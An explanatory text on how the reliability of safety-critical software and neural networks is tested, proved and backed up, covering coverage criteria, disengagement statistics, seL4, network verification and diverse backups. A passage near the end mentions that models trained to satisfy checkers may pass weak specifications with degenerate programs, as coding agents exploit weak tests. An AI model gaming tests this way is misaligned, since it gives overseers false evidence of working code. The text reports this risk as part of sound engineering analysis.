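If a program is small enough, engineers can test everything it can do and don't need statistics. The voting logic of the four-channel reactor trip has only 16 possible inputs, and a technician could check them all in minutes. A program with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million combinations, which would take about 17 minutes to test at 1,000 tests a second. With 64 inputs, testing every combination at that rate would take nearly 600 million years.

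Stored values add to the number of cases to test. The Therac-25 fault in Yakima appeared at only one value of a counter, so a tester would have had to try each input with each value to be sure of finding it. Interactions between components also multiply the cases, so Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, advise designers to keep the number of interacting components low.

When exhaustive testing is out of reach, engineers measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised. The main aviation software standard requires a strict form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for the most critical programs. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take a warning that should sound when an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up:

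| Test | Aircraft low? | Gear up? | Warning should sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in altitude, and tests 1 and 3 only in the gear. If the programmer forgot to include the gear, the program would still pass tests 1 and 2 but fail test 3. The first two tests alone would satisfy a weaker standard of coverage, because they produce both outcomes. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests of this kind, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

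Tests with full coverage can still miss faults. In the program with a limit of 664°F instead of 644°F, tests at 600°F and 700°F exercise both outcomes and give the right answers. Only a test between the two limits would reveal the error. Engineers can use coverage to find the parts they have not tested, but it does not give them a failure probability.

For a neural network, code coverage shows almost nothing. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers in the same order for every input, so a single photograph may run nearly every line. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are data rather than code. Some researchers count how many of the network's artificial neurons become active during tests, but that ignores which neurons are active together. A network with 1,000 neurons, each either active or inactive, has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of activity, and tests can reach only a tiny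 fraction of them.

### Hard cases, injected faults and faster tests

Most random driving is uneventful, so developers of self-driving cars also test deliberately difficult situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 10,000. Engineers would need 3 million random trips without such a crash to show that these encounters cause fewer than one crash per million trips. If they instead stage the encounter 300 times without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the crash probability per encounter. Multiplying that by 1 in 10,000 gives the same limit of one crash per million trips, with 300 tests instead of 3 million.

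This saving depends on a good estimate of how often the encounter happens and on staged versions that vary as real ones do. Staged tests also cover only dangers that someone thought of. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that a fleet can pass every scenario on a list and still have an unknown crash rate, because the list doesn't include how often each scenario occurs.

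Testing on hard cases may also find faults that rarely cause failures. A hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years together add 0.02 failures a year, while one fault that causes a failure every five years adds 0.2. Random testing tends to find the more frequent fault first, since it finds faults roughly in proportion to how often they cause failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

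Many of these tests run in simulators, which can also include crashes too dangerous to stage. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. However, simulators leave out some features of real roads, and engineers have no rigorous way to calculate how much error this causes in the estimated crash rate.

Fault injection tests how a system responds when one of its parts fails. Engineers might freeze a sensor reading, drop a message or make a tool return an error, then check whether the system detects the problem, limits the harm and recovers. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers injected errors into the object-detection and positioning modules of a self-driving car. An error in one module made errors in the others more likely, so multiplying the modules' separate reliabilities would have misestimated the system's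 reliability. In similar experiments on AI agents, reliability depended on the surrounding software as well as the model.

Engineers can speed up tests of mechanical parts by increasing the stress, such as by running a bearing hot, because they know how heat affects wear. Software rarely has a comparable relationship between stress and failure. Corrupted inputs and heavy loads expose faults, but Littlewood and Strigini regard such stress tests mainly as an aid to debugging, because nobody knows how to convert the results into a failure rate for normal use.

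Running the tests faster than real time is sounder, but it works much better for systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, a system that received one input a day could reach its expected first failure after 1.3 years of testing, even at the one-in-a-billion level. A flight controller that processes ten inputs a second would need more than a million years. This favours protection systems, which rarely have to act and can often be simple as well.

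### Reliability growth

Developers normally repair the faults they find, so a program's failure rate should fall during testing. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the times between failures to estimate the current rate or predict a future one. It lets engineers use the whole failure history instead of starting the count again after every repair, but it assumes that repairs work and that the trend will continue.

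These models are useful for ordinary software. In data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 time units after 40 repairs to 1,054 after 130. Between those two points, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the program became less than four times as reliable. Once the faults that caused frequent failures were fixed, the remaining faults took longer to find, and fixing each one improved reliability less.

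Butler and Finelli showed that testing falls far short of aviation targets. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending that trend, they found that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a one-in-a-billion failure probability for a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Even an exactly correct model of how reliability grows with each repair would barely shorten the test.

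### Did self-driving cars improve?

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company, their model expects the number of disengagements in month t to be

miles driven × e^(α + βt)

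where α sets the starting rate per mile and β is the trend. A negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Trend (β) | Dispersion (φ) | Corrected standard error of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 |
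| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the fewest per mile, because it drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox drove only about 100,000. Waymo's trend was a fall of about 2% a month, or 40% over the two years. To tell whether this was improvement or luck, we need to know how much the monthly counts vary by chance.

The model begins with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a given rate. The variance of such a count equals its expected value. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so a typical month should have differed from the expected number by about three. The dispersion φ is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all the months, divided by the number of months minus two, because the model has two fitted parameters. It should be close to 1 if the counts follow a Poisson distribution.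 Waymo's was 2.03, so its counts had about twice the expected variance, which statisticians call overdispersion.

Because more scatter makes any trend less certain, the standard error of β must be multiplied by √2.03, or 1.42, which raises Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016. The estimated trend stays at −0.021, but it is now 1.3 standard errors from zero instead of 1.9, which was already just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The corrected 95% range runs from a fall of about 70% over the two years to a rise of about 30%. Waymo may well have improved, but these data cannot show it, and Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor rather than reporting progress. Cruise and Pony AI still show clear improvement after the correction.

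The extra scatter could come from changes in the fleet or its routes, or from clusters of events, such as when one set of roadworks causes several disengagements in a week. The correction widens the margin of error but does not identify the cause.

Disengagements are also a poor substitute for crashes, because they leave out dangerous moments when nobody took over and a company could reduce them by choosing easier routes. Zhao and colleagues (2020) warned against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements. Salako and Muhammad (2026) showed in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that missing detail can also mislead. They studied records that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it braked for nothing or missed a real danger. Even an analyst who tried to use such records cautiously could reach dangerously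 optimistic conclusions.

### When the system or its use changes

A change in use can raise the failure rate of unchanged software. Suppose an agent fails on one easy request in 10,000 and one hard request in 100. If 1% of requests are hard, it fails about once in 5,000 requests. If customers learn to trust it and 10% of their requests become hard, it fails about once in 900. Tests on the earlier mix of requests were accurate for that mix, but they underestimate the new failure rate.

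Some of the old evidence may still count if there is good reason to think the new conditions are no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. There, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provided as much evidence as about 120 summer scenarios without one, and further winter driving would have added little.

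An update to the software raises the same problem. In the 2020 example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death when its developer releases a new version. Zhao and colleagues calculated that if the developer is 99% sure the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles to support the original claim. If the developer is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than the first version did. This is because the first calculation started from 90% confidence in an ambitious safety goal, while the second starts from only a weaker belief about how the two versions compare.

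High confidence in an update is easier to justify for a rule-based system, because engineers can read what changed and work out which behaviours it affects. Retraining a neural network, by contrast, can change every weight. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component probably can't support reliability claims about the new version, because nobody can explain the models well enough to carry the results over. For agents, Pan and colleagues also recommend documenting any change to the prompt, tools or workflow and retesting whatever it affects.

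Frequent updates therefore limit the reliability an owner can show from experience with one version. If an agent handles 500 refunds a day and its supplier replaces the model every 60 days, each version processes 30,000 refunds. Even if all of them are correct, by the rule of three the owner can show only that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

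## What can be proved about software and neural networks?

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets a written specification. Such a proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only one. Engineers have verified whole programs of several thousand lines this way, and they have proved narrower properties of neural networks with millions of weights. In both cases the result depends on assumptions about the equipment and on whether the specification describes what people want.

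### A proof about a pump

Suppose a controller fills a tank that is 100 cm deep. It reads the water level once a second. It switches the pump off if the reading is 90 cm or more, switches it on if the reading is 50 cm or less, and otherwise leaves it alone. The property to prove is that the level always stays below 95 cm.

The proof assumes that the sensor is wrong by at most 2 cm, that the pump raises the level by at most 3 cm a second and obeys commands immediately, and that no other water gets in. Suppose the level is below 95 cm at the start of some second. If the pump runs during that second, the reading was below 90 cm, so the true level was below 92 cm and stays below 95 cm. If the pump is off, the level cannot rise. Either way, the level is still below 95 cm at the start of the next second, so a tank that starts below 95 cm stays below it forever, whatever sequence of readings arrives.

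An invariant is a condition that every step of a program preserves. In larger proofs, most of the work goes into invariants. A proof about real code also has to account for the computer's arithmetic. A proof that the Therac-25's one-byte counter never returned to zero would have failed, because repeatedly adding one to a byte eventually gives zero. To prove that Ariane 5's converted number fitted into 16 bits, engineers would have had to write down a maximum horizontal speed. That limit would have been false for the new rocket, but it would have been documented.

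The theorem assumes that the relays work, so it remains true even if one sticks and the tank overflows. The specification can also be too weak. This one doesn't require the tank to have any water in it, so a controller that never switches the pump on meets it.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code always follows an abstract specification of its behavior. If their assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash or enter an endless loop, and malformed requests from other programs cannot subvert it.

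seL4 is small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, which controls the processor directly. The proof has 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that maintains seL4, compares it to a stack of paper half a metre high. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it took about 20, of which nine went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would need about six person-years of proof the next time.

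Before verification began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the design, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Updating a proof after the code changes can take a lot of work. When the team added a call that combined several existing ones, programming took a day and updating the proof took less than a week. Another new feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. Proof still compares well with statistical testing, because the parts of a proof that a change does not affect remain valid, while a change can make most of the earlier test evidence useless.

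The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. The team later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so it no longer relies on the compiler. According to the seL4 project, faults could remain in the start-up code, the assembly code and the handling of the processor's memory caches. The online essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that the version that runs on several processor cores at once is still unverified.

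### Random tests against a proved compiler

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and a faulty compiler can translate a correct program into incorrect instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one version's output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably at fault.

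"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and translated others incorrectly without warning.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found six bugs that produced wrong code in CompCert's front end, which first interprets the C text and had no proof at the time. Two more bugs came from an incomplete formal description of the PowerPC processor. It left out the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction, so CompCert could produce a number that did not fit. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so no harm followed. Csmith also found a handful of crashes. Yang and colleagues found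 no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages after about six years of processor time, though they found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler.

This is unusually direct evidence that proof works, because the same tool tested verified and unverified programs that do the same job. The faults it found in the verified compiler were in code without a proof or in a wrong assumption about the hardware. But Csmith did not generate text strings or decimal arithmetic, so it could not find errors in how compilers handle them. Ordinary bug fixing also closed much of the gap between the verified and unverified compilers. In 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, ran a million tests on LLVM overnight without finding a failure. Some of LLVM's remaining bugs may be ones that Csmith's programs cannot trigger.

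### Proving a property of a small neural network

A neural network is also a program, so in principle engineers can prove things about it. Most of the networks in this field use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Here is a network with two inputs, such as two sensor readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and one hidden layer of two ReLUs:

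h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to use the input ranges to calculate bounds for each value in the network. Since x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2.

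That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, which cannot happen, because h₁ is positive only when x₁ is larger and h₂ only when x₂ is larger. Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, then h₁ is 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The property therefore holds for every possible pair of readings. If the engineer had wanted a limit of 0.8, the search would have found a counterexample such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

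Splitting on every ReLU quickly becomes impossible. A network with n of them can need 2ⁿ cases, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, and for 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Modern tools therefore try to get tighter bounds before they split. Between −1 and 1, the ReLU of a number z is never more than (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both neurons gives

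y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the proof doesn't need to be split into cases. The straight lines kept the connection between the two neurons, which the simple ranges had lost.

### What a proved property looks like

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for drones, which advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of actions took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, to imitate the table, and together these take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

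Ten properties of these networks first appeared in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of the first practical methods for such proofs. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians, so it is coming almost directly towards the drone
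- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more

Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The researchers checked this property on 42 networks, and it held in all of them for every combination of values in those ranges.

The result is still modest, because at those speeds the aircraft close 1,800 feet in less than a second, and by then no turn the system can advise would make much difference. The property rules out an absurd answer in an emergency, but showing that the drone avoids collisions would require a proof about the whole encounter, including how both aircraft move after each advisory.

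Property 2 was that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the mistake the proof tool had found was in the property.

### How large a network can tools handle?

Proof tools are much faster than in 2017, when checking one ACAS Xu property on a single network took about 50 hours and checking another timed out. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The property held in 139 combinations and failed in 47. Some of the speedup comes from better hardware.

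The table gives the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on some of the competition's test sets. The parameters are mainly the network's weights.

| Test set | Parameters per network | Properties | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
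| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The type of property matters at least as much as the size of the network. The tool proved every property of the largest network, VGG16, and none for the traffic signs. The VGG16 properties concern small changes to particular photographs, sometimes to a single pixel. The drone property concerns how a control loop behaves across a region of states, which is closer to what an engineer needs, but its network has only 275 parameters. The percentages are not success rates for typical images, because the designers of some test sets removed the easy cases.

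The traffic-sign result shows that an accurate network isn't necessarily robust. Two of the three networks classified more than 95% of German test signs correctly, yet for most of the images in the test, a small change to the pixels would alter the answer. An attacker might look for these worst-case changes, but random noise would rarely produce them.

"Proved" also means less here than it does for seL4. The theorem prover behind seL4 can export its proofs for a small independent program to check. Most network verifiers give only an answer, which rounding errors and bugs can make wrong. In the competition's main track, the winner gave one wrong answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Anyone can confirm a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample, but a reported proof has to be taken on trust. The tool ACT reported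 proofs of all 200 properties in a set of image networks, while the winner reported 123. ACT may well be right, but the set's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so the set was unlikely to reveal false proofs. Ladner and colleagues want tools to supply checkable proofs eventually.

### Why nobody can prove that a car will not hit a pedestrian

ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation with a few inequalities. A camera image, however, is a list of brightness values. Proving that a network detects every pedestrian would require a formula for which of those lists show a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, and it would largely remove the need for the network.

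Researchers instead prove a narrower claim, that no change below a certain size to a photograph whose correct label they know will alter the network's answer. In one test set, each colour value can change by at most 2 steps out of 255. In another, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Putting a pedestrian in a different coat would change the image far more than either of these.

Obtaining even this limited guarantee reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image networks trained to make proofs easier. One classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, and the winning tool could prove that 66.0% would keep their correct label if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps. Another network classified 57.2% correctly, and the proved share was 35.5% for changes of up to 8 steps.

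Researchers can partly get round this problem by training a second network to generate images from a few understandable numbers, such as the distance to the car in front, and attaching it to the network they want to verify. A formula can then describe the combined network's inputs. The winning tool proved 59 of 60 such properties for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, and disproved the other. These proofs cover a range of positions and angles, but only for images that the generator can produce, so they don't cover fog if the generator never draws it. They also assume that the generator shows the world accurately, which can only be tested.

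### AI that writes proofs

Since 2025, language models have made proofs about ordinary software much easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether models could write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, where an automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps. The rate was 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the proof usually has to spell out more steps. On Dafny verification alone, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

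The problems differed between languages, which could explain some of the gap. But *AlgoVeri* (2026) specified the same algorithms in all three, and Dafny was still the easiest for the models. All these scores are from models available at the time, and newer ones would probably do better.

Verifying a kernel is a much larger task than solving short benchmark problems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* comes closer to it with a system that combines a language model with conventional proof tools. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from the seL4 kernel, but people had already worked out what those theorems should be. Choosing the right invariants was a large part of the original effort, so this figure does not mean that the system could have done 77.6% of the work.

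AI has also started to build the proof tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the neural network competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner, and the organisers found no wrong answers. One of the researchers, Stanley Bak, also helped organise the competition, although every tool ran under the same rules. Nobody has proved Vibecheck itself correct, so the case for trusting it rests on its good test record, which is the kind of evidence that formal verification is supposed to improve on.

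### Does simple code keep its advantage?

Large programs would remain harder to prove than small ones even if AI made proofs much easier. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's designers, explains that the effort of a proof grows with roughly the square of the size of the specification. If AI cut that effort 100-fold, the same amount of work would cover a specification only ten times as long. The Darlington reactor's control system has 500,000 lines, about 57 times as many as seL4. If specifications grow in proportion to code, proving it would take about 3,300 times the effort. The seL4-specific proof took 11 person-years, so a proof for Darlington would take roughly 36,000 person-years, or 360 with the 100-fold reduction.

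Splitting a program into modules makes it easier to verify, because several small proofs take less effort than one large one. In theory, ten equal modules would cut the total effort to a tenth. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the modules also need specifications for how they fit together, and seL4's functions depend on each other too much to separate.

The rule comes from proofs that people wrote by hand, and it may not hold for proofs written by AI. Computing time is also much easier to buy than experts' time. If proofs become cheap enough, code size could stop being the main obstacle, but someone would still have to decide what the code should do.

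Writing seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months, while the proof took 11 person-years. If the proof took a hundredth of the effort, it would need less than six person-weeks, and the specification would be the larger job. A computer also cannot check that the specification is right, because only people know what they wanted. Trying to prove that the British flight-plan software met its requirements would have exposed its missing logic, but MCAS would have passed the same check because it did what its designers had specified.

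Using AI to write the program makes a weak specification more dangerous. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that deletes everything passes, because an empty list is in order. A human programmer would never submit that, but a model trained to satisfy the checker might, just as coding agents exploit weak tests. Bursuc and colleagues found that adding a plain-language description of each task did not significantly improve the models' results, so models may satisfy a mistaken specification as readily as a correct one.

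AI can draft specifications too, but people who rely on them still have to read them. Simple controllers therefore have a more lasting advantage here. An engineer can read the whole specification of a reactor trip in an afternoon and notice what is missing, which is one reason to hope that a small backup program has no faults. For an AI agent that handles refunds, "never refund more than the customer paid" is easy to specify and, if a small program approves each payment, easy to prove, but "refund the customers who deserve it" is hard to specify or prove.

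## Can a simple system keep a capable one safe?

Engineers can sometimes combine a capable controller with a simple one. The capable controller does the work, and a small, well-verified program or circuit can override it. The whole system can then be much safer than the capable controller alone, even if nobody can verify that controller. But this works only if the simple part detects danger in time and has a safe action to take.

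### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, has a capable controller, a simple trusted one, and a switch that chooses between them. Sha explains the idea with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a team has a fast sort that is too complicated to verify. It also has a proven-correct bubble sort, which slowly swaps neighbouring items until they are all in order. The fast sort runs first. It can rearrange items only through a small verified routine, so it cannot add, lose or change any. The routine then checks in one pass that the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast sort overruns a time limit, the bubble sort sorts the list instead.

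The output is correct whatever the fast sort does, so a fault there can only delay the result, though the delay can be long. For a million items, a good fast sort needs about 20 million comparisons and a bubble sort up to 500 billion. At 100 million comparisons a second, the fast sort takes a fifth of a second, while the bubble sort can take nearly an hour and a half.

A sorted list is easy to check, but there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex instead checks whether the trusted controller could still recover after the command. Take a car that a learned planner is driving at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry. The trusted controller can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

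1. The planner proposes a command.
2. The switch calculates the car's position and speed a tenth of a second later if it carries out that command.
3. If the brakes could still stop the car in time from there, the switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the switch discards the command and the trusted controller brakes.

If the planner proposes accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, the car will travel about 2 metres in the next tenth of a second and reach 20.3 metres per second. It will then need 20.3² / (2 × 6), or 34.3 metres, to stop. The switch therefore blocks the command if the lorry is less than about 36.4 metres away. Every command the switch allows leaves the car able to stop, so the car never hits the lorry. This argument works step by step, like the proof about the pump and the water tank, and requires no assumptions about the planner.

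The backup relies on an assumption about the brakes. If a wet road halves their force, the switch must act at about 71 metres. If the car cannot detect a wet road, its designers must assume the road is always wet, and the car will brake far too early in dry weather. A simple backup can therefore limit how well the capable controller performs even when nothing is wrong.

According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the capable part cannot corrupt the trusted part, that the trusted part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite those faults. For example, a planner that used up all the computer's memory could cause a perfect brake controller on the same machine to fail.

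Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controls use sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747, where they had been in use for over 25 years. Control laws are the formulas that turn the pilots' inputs into movements of the control surfaces. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the backup could keep it stable. The 747's record is good evidence that engineers understood these control laws, but the laws still had to suit a different aircraft.

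The untrusted part can also be a person. After major surgery, some patients control their own morphine pump, and Sha points out that the pump has to be safe however the patient uses the button.

### Why two reliable programs may fail together

If a main program and its backup each fail on one demand in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one demand in a million. But identical copies do not fail independently, as Ariane 5 and the British air traffic outage showed, and programs written by different people often do not either.

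The classic evidence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. In a million further tests, six versions never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times. If the failures had been independent, more than one version would have failed on about 126 of the tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed.

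Some pairs were almost useless as backups for each other. One version from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a version from the University of California at Irvine failed on every one of those tests. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures for that pair would have been less than one. The programmers had made similar mistakes about geometry without copying from each other. For example, more than one forgot that three points are in a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

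Two programs can fail together more often than their separate failure rates imply, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each program fails on 10% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 10,000. That is ten times better than one program alone, but a hundred times worse than the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

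AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, and in 2026 two groups tested whether these versions fail more independently than versions written by people. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents from several companies, in three programming languages. Two or more of the 48 accepted versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Most of the faulty versions drew the wrong circle around three points, and changing the agent or the language did not eliminate the shared failures.

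Voting still helped: single versions failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote averaged 131 failures. The worst group failed 419 times because its versions shared a fault and outvoted any correct answer. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit with 12 models and 224 short programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain.

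Both results agree with Knight and Leveson's conclusion that several versions may well be worth having, but that nobody should calculate their combined reliability by multiplying their individual failure probabilities. An engineer therefore still needs another way to work out how reliable a particular pair is.

### A backup that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found one for a special case, in which the backup is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. They call such a backup "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail however long it runs. Channel A is the complex main system and channel B is the simple backup, and either can shut the plant down. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

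1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's perfection is a fixed fact about the finished program and does not change from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

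The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

The last step would not work if it used the probability that B fails on a demand, because a demand that is hard for A may also be hard for B. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) compare the situation to drawing balls from two urns. One holds every demand that A could face, and the other holds every program that B's developers might have written. Drawing a faulty program from the second urn does not affect which demand is drawn from the first.

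Being 99% confident that a backup is faultless can be more useful than having good evidence that it fails only once in 1,000 demands. To work out the whole system's reliability from that failure rate, an engineer also needs to know how much the backup's failures overlap with the main system's, which is usually unknown.

The 99% confidence that the backup is perfect has to come mainly from its simplicity and from proof. Testing helps less, because a program with a very rare fault will pass almost any number of tests. Zhao and his co-authors showed that, under cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successes might not raise confidence in perfection. A single failure rules out perfection. Littlewood and Rushby argue that developers who find a fault during the final assessment must replace the whole backup, since they can no longer claim their process produced a perfect one.

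Zhao and colleagues therefore also considered a "quasi-perfect" backup, which fails with a probability of no more than some tiny number ε. If p_B is now the probability that B falls short of this standard, the bound becomes

ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

If ε is one in a million and the other figures are unchanged, the bound is about 1.1 in 100,000. This is hardly any worse than before, and successful tests can now count as evidence. But by the rule of three, showing that ε is that small by testing alone would take 3 million demands without a failure.

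### Sizewell B

Littlewood and Rushby's idea came from an early-1990s attempt to assess the protection system of Sizewell B, an English nuclear reactor. Its primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tested its own hardware and managed spare equipment. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was faultless, so the requirement was only that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hardwired, did much less and did not rely on software. Littlewood and Rushby think engineers might have been able to claim it had no design faults. The 1 in 100 in their example is an illustration, not an official figure for Sizewell.

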